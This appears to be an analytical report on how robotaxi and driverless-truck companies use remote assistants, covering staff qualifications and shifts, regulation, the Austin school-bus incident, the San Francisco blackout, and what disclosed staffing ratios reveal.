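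Waymo's Philippine staff must have upper-intermediate English and a valid Philippine driving licence, and the company trains them on the road rules of the places they serve. Markey's office considers this inadequate because a foreign licence does not show that the holder has passed an American test of the rules of the road.

An American driving licence, however, is only a rough qualification for remote assistance. States issue licences and set many of their own traffic rules, so an assistant licensed in Michigan has not passed a test on California's. A driving test also measures skills that an assistant never uses. Motional employs a few remote assistants who cannot get a licence because of a physical disability, and Markey's office treated that as markedly different from Waymo's policy. Motional's exception suggests that knowing the rules matters more than being able to drive.

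Aurora has a more practical reason to require an American licence, which lets it check an applicant's driving record and exclude people with serious offences. Waymo also requires a clean record and keeps verifying its Philippine staff's licences, but Markey's office did not examine how complete the foreign records are. A test on American road rules and a reliable check of past driving would address most of the concern, wherever the person works.

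### Hours, breaks and drug tests

The letters give more detail on working conditions than on anything else Markey asked about. All seven companies check applicants' backgrounds or driving records, but their tests and shifts differ considerably.

| Company | Drug and alcohol checks | Shifts and breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Before hiring, then on reasonable suspicion | 12 hours, day or night, on three or four days a week; lunch and other breaks away from the desk |
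| May Mobility | Questions about sobriety and a manager's assessment before every shift | 8 hours 15 minutes, including 80 minutes of breaks |
| Motional | Possible test if someone shows signs of impairment | Not stated |
| Nuro | Regular tests modelled on federal transport rules | Not stated |
| Tesla | Before hiring, then random, on suspicion and after accidents | About 7.5 hours at the desk, two 15-minute breaks and a 30-minute lunch; at most five days in a row |
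| Waymo | Before hiring, then a random test for 45% of staff every three months, and on suspicion | Typically nine hours, some overnight; staff can log out when tired |
| Zoox | Before hiring; dismissal for breaking the policy | Regular breaks; hours not stated |

Aurora's staff average 42 hours a week across two work patterns, one of 48 hours and one of 36. Its trucks need staff around the clock. May Mobility's staff mostly work in the daytime and must take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. Before each shift, they answer questions about whether they are well rested. Aurora does not state how often its staff take breaks, so a long shift with few requests might be less tiring than the table suggests, but staff might also find it harder to stay alert.

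Waymo's random testing averages 1.8 tests per person a year. Waymo also tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which is closer to what the job requires than a driving test. Motional trains its remote assistants for about 60 days. May Mobility's trainees start with a multi-day course and simulations, then help real vehicles under supervision, first off public roads and then on them.

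All of this comes from the employers, and the letters contain no evidence on which arrangement produces fewer mistakes. The companies probably have some, since Waymo scores its staff's answers and May Mobility keeps a database of its staff's interactions with vehicles. If these data show that accuracy falls after eight or ten hours, a regulator would have a sound basis for limiting shifts. Until someone publishes or audits such data, a fixed limit would be a guess based on other jobs, though perhaps a sensible precaution for 12-hour night shifts.

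### The federal response

Markey wanted the federal government to settle these differences. On 31 March he urged NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) also announced that he would soon introduce a bill with reporting requirements and standards for location, delay and qualifications. His staff had then found no federal standards for remote assistance.

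NHTSA can set conditions for an individual company through a federal exemption. Zoox's robotaxis operate under one that expressly allows remote assistance and sets training and reporting requirements, according to Nalevanko. But that exemption applies only to Zoox, so it does not create a common standard.

Federal regulators and lawmakers have since focused on emergency scenes. In July NHTSA told developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. A House bill introduced in August would require a 24-hour emergency hotline and a NHTSA rule on how vehicles support responders, but Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes it as unlikely to advance in this Congress. The transport department's September strategy for automated vehicles creates no binding obligations.

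Another bill, the AV Safety Data Act, would collect some of the missing data by making companies report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and certain injuries (summarised by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Markey introduced it in January, before his inquiry began. Stoppages are easier to define than help requests, and they directly affect people on the street. But a stoppage count would miss a car that received bad advice and kept moving.

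The draft SELF DRIVE Act, from Representatives Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell, would instead create a national store of crash and mileage data. According to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026), state and local agencies could use the data but could not require the same crash reports separately. Smart Cities Dive reported that the draft would also stop states from regulating vehicles whose makers had filed a safety case with NHTSA, though it might allow rules on vehicles already in use. If Congress passes it, courts may have to decide whether a state rule about remote staff counts as regulating the vehicle.

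A House transport bill in May took a similar approach to driverless trucks. Manufacturers would write their own safety cases to show that their trucks were at least as safe as those with human drivers. In Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* (2026), Marc Scribner, a transport analyst at the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, said he supported this because nobody yet agrees on the right performance standard. A safety case could cover remote staff in detail, but whether it did would depend on the manufacturer and on how closely the regulator examined it.

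### California's rule for remote drivers

California already regulates some of the work of remote staff. Zoox trains its remote staff under the state's rules, and the Department of Motor Vehicles reviews Nuro's assistants in California and adds them to the company's permits. Since July 2026, a person must answer each driverless fleet's emergency line within 30 seconds. Companies must direct their vehicles to leave or avoid an emergency area within two minutes of an official message.

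Senate Bill 1246, by State Senator Dave Cortese, originally went much further. According to the California Legislature's *SB 1246*, an analysis of an earlier version, both remote drivers and remote assistants would have had to work in the United States and hold a California licence. The bill also included a minimum staffing ratio. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that it imposed the same requirements on two roles with very different tasks.

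Governor Gavin Newsom signed a narrower version on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect in July 2028. According to Legal 500, the final law's location and licence requirements apply only to remote drivers. Waymo can keep its Philippine assistants if the state accepts that they advise and do not drive. Tesla's remote staff already work in the United States and hold American licences, so the rule mostly requires what the companies told Markey they already do. It would matter more for a company that wanted to drive cars in the United States from abroad.

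The law's other requirements may have a greater effect. Companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions, which addresses one possible cause of a backlog in a blackout. But that capacity is little use without staff to answer, and the final law, as Legal 500 summarises it, sets no staffing ratio. Companies must also send local technicians to vehicles that are stuck or blocking emergency access. Cities and counties can seek up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes during an emergency.

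Every quarter, companies must give the Department of Motor Vehicles records of crashes, immobilised vehicles, obstructions and technicians' response times, and the department must publish summaries for each manufacturer. Legal 500's list of these records does not include help requests or how often remote staff changed a vehicle's plan. Californians will therefore learn how often a fleet's vehicles get stuck, but they still will not know how often remote staff prevented this.

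A revised bill from November before the District of Columbia council would let the Department of For-Hire Vehicles limit remote operators' hours, set staffing ratios and require a driver's licence, according to Rogers (2026), *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize*. The effect on Waymo would depend on whether "remote operators" includes people who only give advice, and on whether the department accepts a foreign licence.

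## Whether the vehicle can refuse bad advice

People who call for licences, shorter shifts and local staff assume that a remote assistant's mistake can affect what happens on the road. Companies whose remote staff only advise the vehicle say this rarely happens, because the ADS checks each piece of advice and rejects anything unsafe. German law requires a similar check for manoeuvres that would endanger people. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, acted on a wrong answer from an assistant and illegally passed a school bus that was picking up children.

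### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the Austin incident. It was published by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. At about 7:55 am on 12 January, in clear daylight, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side of the bus, were extended. Texas law required drivers to stop.

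An empty Waymo car approached the school bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed in the lane to its right. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

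The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered wrongly, what was on the screen or how long the reply took. Its preliminary findings date from 3 March, and by early September it had not replaced them or determined a probable cause. When the inquiry opened in January, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*), which means 2027 at the earliest. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, Reuters, 2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the question. The NTSB gives only the order of events, so it is still unknown why the car asked.

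The wrong answer came from one of Waymo's American centres, so a rule requiring American staff would not have prevented it. One mistake is not enough evidence to tell whether staff in Michigan are more or less accurate than staff in the Philippines.

The incident became known because Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arms. Waymo did not have to report it under the federal crash-reporting order because there was no crash. Koopman attributed the large number of reports from Austin mainly to these cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on someone seeing the car. The Los Angeles school district told Education Week (2026) that it had no documented violations around its buses, which is weak evidence of good driving if nobody was recording. An assistant's wrong answer elsewhere could have had the same result without anyone outside Waymo learning of it.

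### Facts, paths and permissions

A remote assistant can give a vehicle a fact about the scene, a path to follow, or permission to do something it would normally avoid. The ADS can check some of this advice much better than the rest.

| Advice | Example | What the vehicle can check | What it may be unable to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | "The bus's signals are off" | Whether the answer contradicts something it has detected with confidence | The point it was unsure about when it sent the question |
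| Path | A line drawn around a parked truck | Whether the path is wide enough and clear of detected people and vehicles | Hazards its sensors have missed, such as wet concrete |
| Permission | Leave to drive on the hard shoulder | Whether the shoulder is clear | Whether the exception to the rule is justified |

A path is the easiest kind of advice to check. In Waymo's video of the car that waited for a cyclist, the assistant supplied a new path, which the ADS could compare with measurements of the street.

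A fact is harder to reject, because the vehicle usually requests one when its own measurements are inconclusive. An ADS that could reliably tell whether the bus's signals were active would not have needed to ask. It could still reject an answer that contradicted other evidence, for instance if an assistant reported a clear lane where the sensors detected a wall. But in Austin, the evidence against the assistant's "No" was a set of lights and two signs, which the car had asked for help interpreting.

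Permission falls in between, since the ADS can confirm that the hard shoulder is empty but often not that it may drive there.

The Austin assistant only reported that the bus's signals were off, but this had the effect of permission because it removed the car's legal reason to wait. The ADS then needed to establish only that the lane ahead was physically clear, which it was. Waymo could therefore keep its promise to reject unsafe paths even as the car broke the law.

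That promise still offers some protection. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo wrote that the sensors and software for avoiding people had remained fully functional during earlier passings. The car would probably have stopped for a child already visible in the lane. But children getting on or off a bus can appear suddenly from behind it or from between other vehicles, and the law makes drivers wait so that nobody has to react in time. Checking for visible obstacles is a poor substitute for waiting because the car can respond only once the child can be seen.

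How far a vehicle should trust an answer also depends on how strongly its own evidence pointed the other way. Suppose the software puts the chance that the bus is loading at 90%, and assistants answer this type of question correctly 99 times out of 100. After a "No", the chance that the bus is loading is still about 8%:

(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.08

If the software had started at 50%, the remaining chance would be 1%. These rates are invented, but they show that even a very accurate assistant may not give enough reason to drive on, because passing a loading bus could kill a child and an unnecessary wait wastes only a little time. The NTSB has not said whether Waymo's ADS combined the assistant's answer with its own estimate or simply accepted it.

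### Cars that may not have asked for help

Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses for months before the Austin assistant's mistake. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a case in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down the other side past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it highly likely that there had been other such incidents.

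The Austin school district released video of 19 school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles between 19 August and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. A district letter quoted by Michigan Public (2025) described a car that drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

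Waymo traced part of the problem to a software release that reached most of its cars in mid-September. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the ADS predicted what other road users would do, so it could treat a car stopped for a bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for this fault in December, having already updated them all between 5 and 17 November. After the update, getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for an active school bus.

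Waymo's description of the fault mentions no help requests. The ADS reached the wrong conclusion on its own, which suggests that the cars did not ask for help but does not prove it. NHTSA asked about this directly in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December. It asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance at school buses and how the ADS or an assistant decides that a car may proceed. For each incident without a safety driver, it also requested the time of any help request and video of any assistance given. Waymo's answers were due by 20 January but have not appeared publicly.

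If the cars did not request help, these incidents show the failure Koopman had warned of, in which a vehicle does not realise it is confused, rather than the failure of 12 January. Some of the Austin videos show cars that did not stop for the bus at all, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. In those cases, the ADS may never have reached a point where it would have sent a question.

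Waymo linked 12 citations to the recalled fault, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations had another cause or one that Waymo had not identified.

### Violations after the software update

The district reported that five of the November incidents came after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may not yet have had the fix, because Waymo was still updating cars until 17 November and the last of the 19 recorded violations was on 14 November. The later cases are clearer. The district's count had risen to 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News, and one of the additional five was the incident with the wrong answer from Michigan.

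The January incident also shows a weakness in the fix. Software that keeps a car stopped for a bus with active signals depends on the car treating the signals as active. An assistant's "No" can lead the car to treat them as inactive, and the software would then let it go even while working as designed.

Audacy reported that the NTSB is also reviewing a violation in Austin on 25 March 2026, as well as Waymo cars that drove past lowered railway crossing arms. On 9 November, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to establish whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is some evidence of improvement,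 because the period includes more than two months of the new school year as well as the summer holidays, when few school buses run. It would be stronger evidence if every city had cameras on its buses.

NHTSA wants to know what caused the incidents after the update. Possible causes include the original fault, a new fault and bad advice, and each would need a different remedy. It is not yet known whether the wrong answer in January was a rare mistake or one of several.

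CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported Waymo's claim that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters every week and do better around the buses than human drivers. Human drivers often break the law. Austin's district mailed more than 6,700 school bus citations between August 2025 and the release of its videos, and on 12 January the other five vehicles passed the bus without remote advice. Koopman roughly calculated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Settling the matter requires the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars encounter, which was among the figures NHTSA requested.

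### Two crashes, and who moved the car

The advice in Austin led a car to move when it should have waited. In two other cases, moving a car after a collision created the danger, and a person directed the movement in only one of them.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over, with the woman underneath. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to roughly 7 mph before it stopped again. She was seriously injured.

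Pulling over is normally a good way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it did harm because the ADS had misinterpreted the collision. Nobody had given it bad advice. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and in November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software so they would stay put after such collisions. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

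Waymo's crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 was much less serious. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), also preliminary, describes how a nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue near her school and quickly crossed the road between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked and hit her with its front right side. Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph before contact.

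The girl fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came.

The Waymo car moved only after someone had been able to look at the scene, a safeguard the Cruise car lacked. This is a real benefit of remote staff, but the two crashes are not a fair test of it, because the girl in Santa Monica had already walked clear and an automatic pull-over might have done no harm. Waymo's cars also generally rely less on human confirmation than this crash suggests. McNamara told Senator Markey that after a collision the ADS pulls over whether or not staff confirm it. The NTSB has not said why the Waymo car stayed in its lane until it received directions.

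A remote assistant can also give the wrong direction. If an assistant told a car to move to the kerb while someone lay beneath it, the ADS could refuse only if it detected the person, and Cruise's sensors and software had failed to interpret that situation correctly. The safest default after hitting a pedestrian is therefore to remain still until somebody has located the pedestrian. In the meantime, the car may block a lane, and an ambulance may have to get around it.

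### What better checks would cost in time

A second assistant could catch a wrong answer. With the invented rates used above, a second "No" would cut the chance that the bus was loading from 8% to about 0.1% if the two assistants' mistakes were independent. The real improvement would be smaller, because two people looking at the same unclear picture are likely to make the same mistake. Waymo could limit the extra work by requiring a second person only when an answer would release a car from a legal duty to wait. A "Yes" would need no confirmation because it would keep the car where it was.

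A second-opinion rule would probably add a few seconds to a handful of requests on a quiet day. During the surge in requests in the San Francisco blackout, it would have lengthened a queue that was already too long. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society calls for emergency planning that allows for overwhelmed remote assistants and blocked roads. The rule would need the same planning.

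Better prompts would be an easier change. The Austin prompt combined two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that it was one with its signals off. An assistant could instead mark separately whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether its lights are flashing and whether a stop arm is out, with an option for "cannot tell". The ADS could then compare each answer with what its sensors detected. NHTSA has asked Waymo how it designs and changes the screens its assistants use, so the wording may already be part of the investigation.

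*Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo also met the Austin district in December to review data on school bus lights in different conditions. If the ADS recognised the signals more reliably, it would need remote assistance less often. This would add no delay on the road, but it would not help with other unfamiliar signs or signals.

Koopman argues for a firmer rule in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He wrote that any need to move can wait until the bus door has closed and its signals are off. Waiting at a school bus delays few people who could lawfully go, because other drivers must stop as well. The ADS would still need a way to proceed if it mistook a parked, empty bus for one that was loading. Waymo could set a time limit, after which two assistants would have to agree before the car moved.

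If companies applied the same rule to every doubt, their cars would block traffic more often. Cars that waited at dark signals helped to block San Francisco's streets, and Austin has recorded 230 issues with self-driving cars since 2023, including blocked traffic, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). A car also obstructed an ambulance at the Austin shooting, although the emergency service said the delay had no significant effect on patient care (Axios, *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026). Waymo's recalled software, however, gave too much weight to keeping out of the way. A sensible rule would keep a car stopped when it is in doubt and moving could break a law that protects people on foot, and leave room for judgement elsewhere.

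None of these changes would affect a car that drives past a bus without sending a request, but the Austin district's proposal would. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could show that its cars obeyed the law. On 24 November, Topka (2025), head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo had stopped or planned to. Waymo refused to suspend service. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company said that its software updates had already made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

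Suspending service twice a day would delay riders far more than pausing at a bus, and it would remove cars from streets where no bus was due. Koopman suggested less drastic measures, such as routing cars away from buses whose positions appear in online tracking apps, or putting safety drivers back in the cars. Rerouting would lengthen some trips and depend on accurate tracking. Safety drivers would add little delay, but Waymo would have to pay the wages that driverless taxis are meant to save. Either measure would have been a reasonable temporary step in Austin after the first few violations, while Waymo's engineers were still finding out why their cars moved.

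## What the disclosed staffing ratios show

Two remote assistants can check each other's answers only if both are free when a vehicle sends a question. Whether they are free depends largely on the staffing ratio, the number of vehicles for each remote worker on duty. Few companies have published enough data to calculate it, and those that have differ in which workers and vehicles they counted.

### The figures so far

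On 17 February 2026 Waymo announced that it had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time, including its Event Response Team. That is one assistant for about 43 vehicles, a ratio the company did not state. In his letter to Senator Markey of the same date, McNamara listed operator-to-vehicle ratios and the rate of help requests as confidential, although the letter contains both numbers needed to calculate the worldwide ratio. He was probably protecting more detailed information. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to decide how many assistants it needs, and a competitor could learn more from the resulting staffing schedule than from a worldwide average.

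The fleet has grown since. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*, from September 2026, reports over 3,800 vehicles. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas with commercial driverless service, up from six cities in February, and notes that Waymo does not disclose its exact fleet sizes or the number of vehicles in service. Jalopnik still used the February figure of 70 assistants. If that figure still held in September, each assistant would cover about 54 vehicles, but McNamara had written that staffing would change as the cars improved.

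In China, the government initially set the staffing ratio. The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) let companies monitor driverless taxis remotely but required other automated vehicles to carry a trained safety person. An article from The AV Market Strategist, republished by Human Progress, says the long-standing requirement was roughly one remote safety operator for every three vehicles. It attributes the rule partly to concern about the jobs of millions of taxi drivers, so the ratio is poor evidence of how much help the vehicles needed.

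Regulators have since loosened the requirement. Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi company, reported one remote operator for every 20 vehicles in early 2025 and aimed for one for every 30 by the end of that year. Its fleet passed 1,700 vehicles in early 2026. A fleet of that size would need 85 operators on duty at the first ratio and 57 at the second.

Cruise disclosed more about its staffing than any other American company. In November 2023, shortly after California suspended its permits, its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said that remote staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4% of the time in complex city traffic. The company reported one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. According to press reports at the time, it had about 1.5 workers of all kinds per car.

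The other companies that answered Markey gave no head counts. May Mobility wrote of "a relatively small number" of assistants at its Michigan headquarters, and Motional has one centre in Las Vegas. Interiano named two Aurora sites, in Texas and Pennsylvania. Tesla's remote staff work in Austin, with a backup team in Palo Alto. Tesla's remote staffing in California would not be comparable with Waymo's in any case, because all of Tesla's robotaxis there still have safety drivers behind the wheel, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*.

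| Fleet or rule | Date | Vehicles per person | Who and what the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | February 2026 | About 43 | Remote assistants on duty, including the crash team; the whole fleet | Calculated from Waymo |
| Waymo | September 2026 | About 54 if staffing had not changed | February's assistants and September's fleet | Fleet size from Jalopnik |
| Pony.ai | Early 2025 | 20, with a target of 30 | Remote operators | Human Progress |
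| Chinese requirement | Before it was loosened | About 3 | Remote safety operators; vehicles on the road | Human Progress |
| Cruise | November 2023 | 15 to 20 | Remote assistants; driverless cars | Cruise |
| Cruise | November 2023 | Fewer than 1 | Workers of all kinds, about 1.5 for each car | Press reports |
| Tesla in California | October 2026 | 1 at most | Safety drivers in the cars, with remote staff in addition | Understanding Robots |
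| Remote driving in Germany | Since December 2025 | 1 | Legal limit for a person steering from a desk | Federal ordinance |
| Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Zoox | February and March 2026 | Not disclosed | Remote staff | Letters to Senator Markey |

### Why the ratios do not compare

Waymo's figure of 70 remote assistants is the number on duty at any given moment, around the clock. Filling 70 positions all week takes 294 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and Jalopnik both reported that Waymo employs 70 assistants, which understates the workforce by a factor of at least four. Comparing that figure with another company's total headcount makes Waymo's cars look far more independent than they are.

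The number of vehicles to count is just as uncertain. Parked or charging cars send few requests, if any, so the relevant number is how many are driving. Waymo's cars cover about 4 million miles a week, or roughly 23,800 miles an hour on average. If they average 15 mph, a plausible speed for city traffic with some freeway driving, about 1,600 of the 3,000 are moving at any time. That gives one assistant for about 23 moving vehicles, close to Cruise's ratio in 2023 and Pony.ai's in 2025. A lower average speed would mean more cars on the road and more moving vehicles per assistant. Pony.ai published its ratio without defining which vehicles it covers, so it is unclear whether to compare it with 1 to 43 or 1 to 23.

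Companies also differ in whom they count. Counting all staff gives a different ratio from counting only remote advisers, and both can be correct for the same fleet. Waymo's count includes its Event Response Team, so fewer than 70 people answer ordinary help requests, but it omits rider support, roadside crews and depot workers. According to Jalopnik, each depot has about 70 workers. If each of the 13 metropolitan areas had only one depot, the depots would employ about 900 people, or one for every four cars.

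The wider count matters most for jobs and costs. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) summarises two studies by researchers at George Washington University. One, based on observation, interviews and job data, found that automation splits some of a taxi driver's tasks among several roles, merges others into new jobs and adds tasks that only a driverless fleet needs. The other study modelled costs and estimated that replacing taxis with robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57 to 76%. That range depends heavily on how many vehicles the researchers assumed each worker could support, a number most companies do not disclose.

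### How much help 70 people can give

The work that reaches remote assistants depends on three quantities:

assistants needed = vehicles moving × requests per vehicle per hour × handling time in hours

A fleet's staffing ratio depends partly on handling time, which is how long a person spends on one request. Suppose 2,000 cars are moving and each sends two requests an hour. If each request takes 30 seconds, the 4,000 requests sent each hour take about 33 hours of work, so the fleet needs about 33 assistants, or one for every 60 cars. If each request takes two minutes, the fleet needs about 133 assistants, or one for every 15 cars, even though the cars are equally capable.

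Reversing the formula gives the most human attention Waymo's cars could receive. Seventy assistants on duty at all times provide about 42 million seconds of working time a week. Spread over 4 million miles and 400,000 trips, that is at most about 10.6 seconds of an assistant's time per mile, or 106 seconds per trip.

The true figures must be lower. Assistants take breaks, and some must be waiting for work so that someone is free when demand rises. Event Response Team members spend part of their shifts on police reports and tow trucks, and some requests only concern whether a car is clean or empty. Waymo also gave its miles and rides as minimums, and higher totals would mean less staff time per mile and per ride. If assistants spent half their time on questions about driving, the figures would fall to about 5 seconds a mile and 53 seconds a trip.

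Even so, the ceiling would allow a lot of help, such as a 30-second request every 2.8 miles or a five-minute request every 28 miles. At the assumed 15 mph, an assistant could be working on a request for about 4% of a car's driving time. Cruise's cars received help for 2 to 4% of the time in 2023. Waymo's published totals are therefore compatible with its cars needing as much human attention as Cruise's did, or far less.

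Cruise had 15 to 20 cars for each assistant, and its cars received help for 2 to 4% of the time, so an assistant would have been busy for 30% to 80% of a shift. If Waymo's assistants were equally busy, its cars would receive help for 1.3% to 3.5% of their driving time. This estimate is rough because it applies Cruise's working pattern to Waymo and assumes an average speed, but it is the best one the public figures support.

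### When many cars need help at once

A company needs more assistants than the average workload requires because requests arrive at random. In the example above, 33 assistants could barely keep up if requests arrived at regular intervals. A standard formula for call centres suggests that the average request would wait about 40 seconds with 34 assistants and less than one second with 40. When 2,000 cars send requests for unrelated reasons, a busy minute in one city tends to coincide with a quiet one elsewhere, so a modest reserve is enough for ordinary variation.

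A blackout, a flood or a street festival removes that protection because the cars then request help for the same reason. If each car in the example sent five times as many requests, the fleet would need 167 assistants instead of 33.

If such a fleet had 70 assistants on duty, twice as many as a normal hour requires, they could answer 140 requests a minute. If every car had to stop until its answer arrived and then drove for six minutes before its next question, the fleet would settle with about 840 cars driving, 70 being helped, and nearly 1,100 waiting almost eight minutes each for an assistant. More than half the fleet would be blocking streets or sitting at the roadside.

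The numbers are invented, and real cars would resolve many of the questions themselves, but the example still shows why a comfortable ratio on an ordinary afternoon is weak evidence about an emergency. Extra staff would help, but a company can also take cars off the road, make them send fewer requests, or make each request quicker to answer. Zoox's general counsel told Markey that the company monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, will make fewer robotaxis available, call in more staff or move work to another centre. Taking cars out of service is the quickest of these when no trained people are waiting nearby, though riders then have to find other transport.

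### The San Francisco power cut

The clearest real case is the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city. Waymo told the state regulator that some traffic signals went dark as early as noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, the company began recalling cars because its depots were losing power. Help requests surged about two hours later, which led Waymo to suspend its ride service. Service resumed the next day except where the power was still out.

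Waymo's first public explanation was *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday, but a "concentrated spike" in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Waymo had introduced these cautious checks during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. By December its fleet was much larger, and the same checks produced far more requests at once.

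The total workload may have been small. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second answer, the answers would have taken about 58 hours. Spread evenly from noon to 11 pm, that work would have needed about five people. Even if it had all fallen within one hour, it would have needed 58 people, fewer than the 70 on duty worldwide two months later. The backlog therefore suggests that answers took much longer than 30 seconds, that cars sent several requests at one junction, or that few qualified assistants were free. Waymo has published neither its handling times nor the number of people on duty that evening, so it is unclear which explanation mattered most.

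The 1,593 long stops lasted at least 53 hours in total. They involved at most 829 cars, which averaged about two long stops each, not the more than 1,500 robotaxis that KQED reported. KQED also reported that Waymo knew of 62 manual retrievals by its roadside crews or tow trucks, equal to 3.9% of the stops. *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that at a hearing of the city's supervisors on 2 March 2026, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood presented video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars.

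Calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders were also delayed. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one waited 53 minutes on hold, KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote in its summary of the hearing that Waymo blamed the same surge for slow answers to both the cars and the hotline. If the Event Response Team was helping with the backlog of cars, fewer of its members would have been free to answer the fire department. A single staffing ratio cannot show when tasks compete for the same staff.

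Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He is mostly right, although the confirmation check was itself a software rule that Waymo had kept from when its fleet was much smaller. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quoted his broader warning: "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem". Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the stoppages showed a need for rules on how companies use remote staff.

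At a conference before the state regulator on 9 January, Waymo's representative said stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company initially claimed that the number of stopped cars was confidential. Three weeks later it published the number voluntarily but reserved the right to keep similar data confidential in future.

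### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main technical fix is to mark an area as blacked out so that fewer cars send requests. This is much quicker than training new remote assistants, but it helps only with dark traffic signals. After an earthquake or a flash flood, the cars might send questions that no engineer had anticipated, and Waymo would again depend on the number of people available to answer.

Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the supervisors at the March hearing that the company analyses demand in detail and can increase its supply of remote assistants accordingly. Waymo described part of this process in its letter to Markey. If one centre fails, the software passes its work to another, and Waymo can bring in additional staff. On the evening of the backlog, any extra capacity Waymo had did not arrive in time to prevent it.

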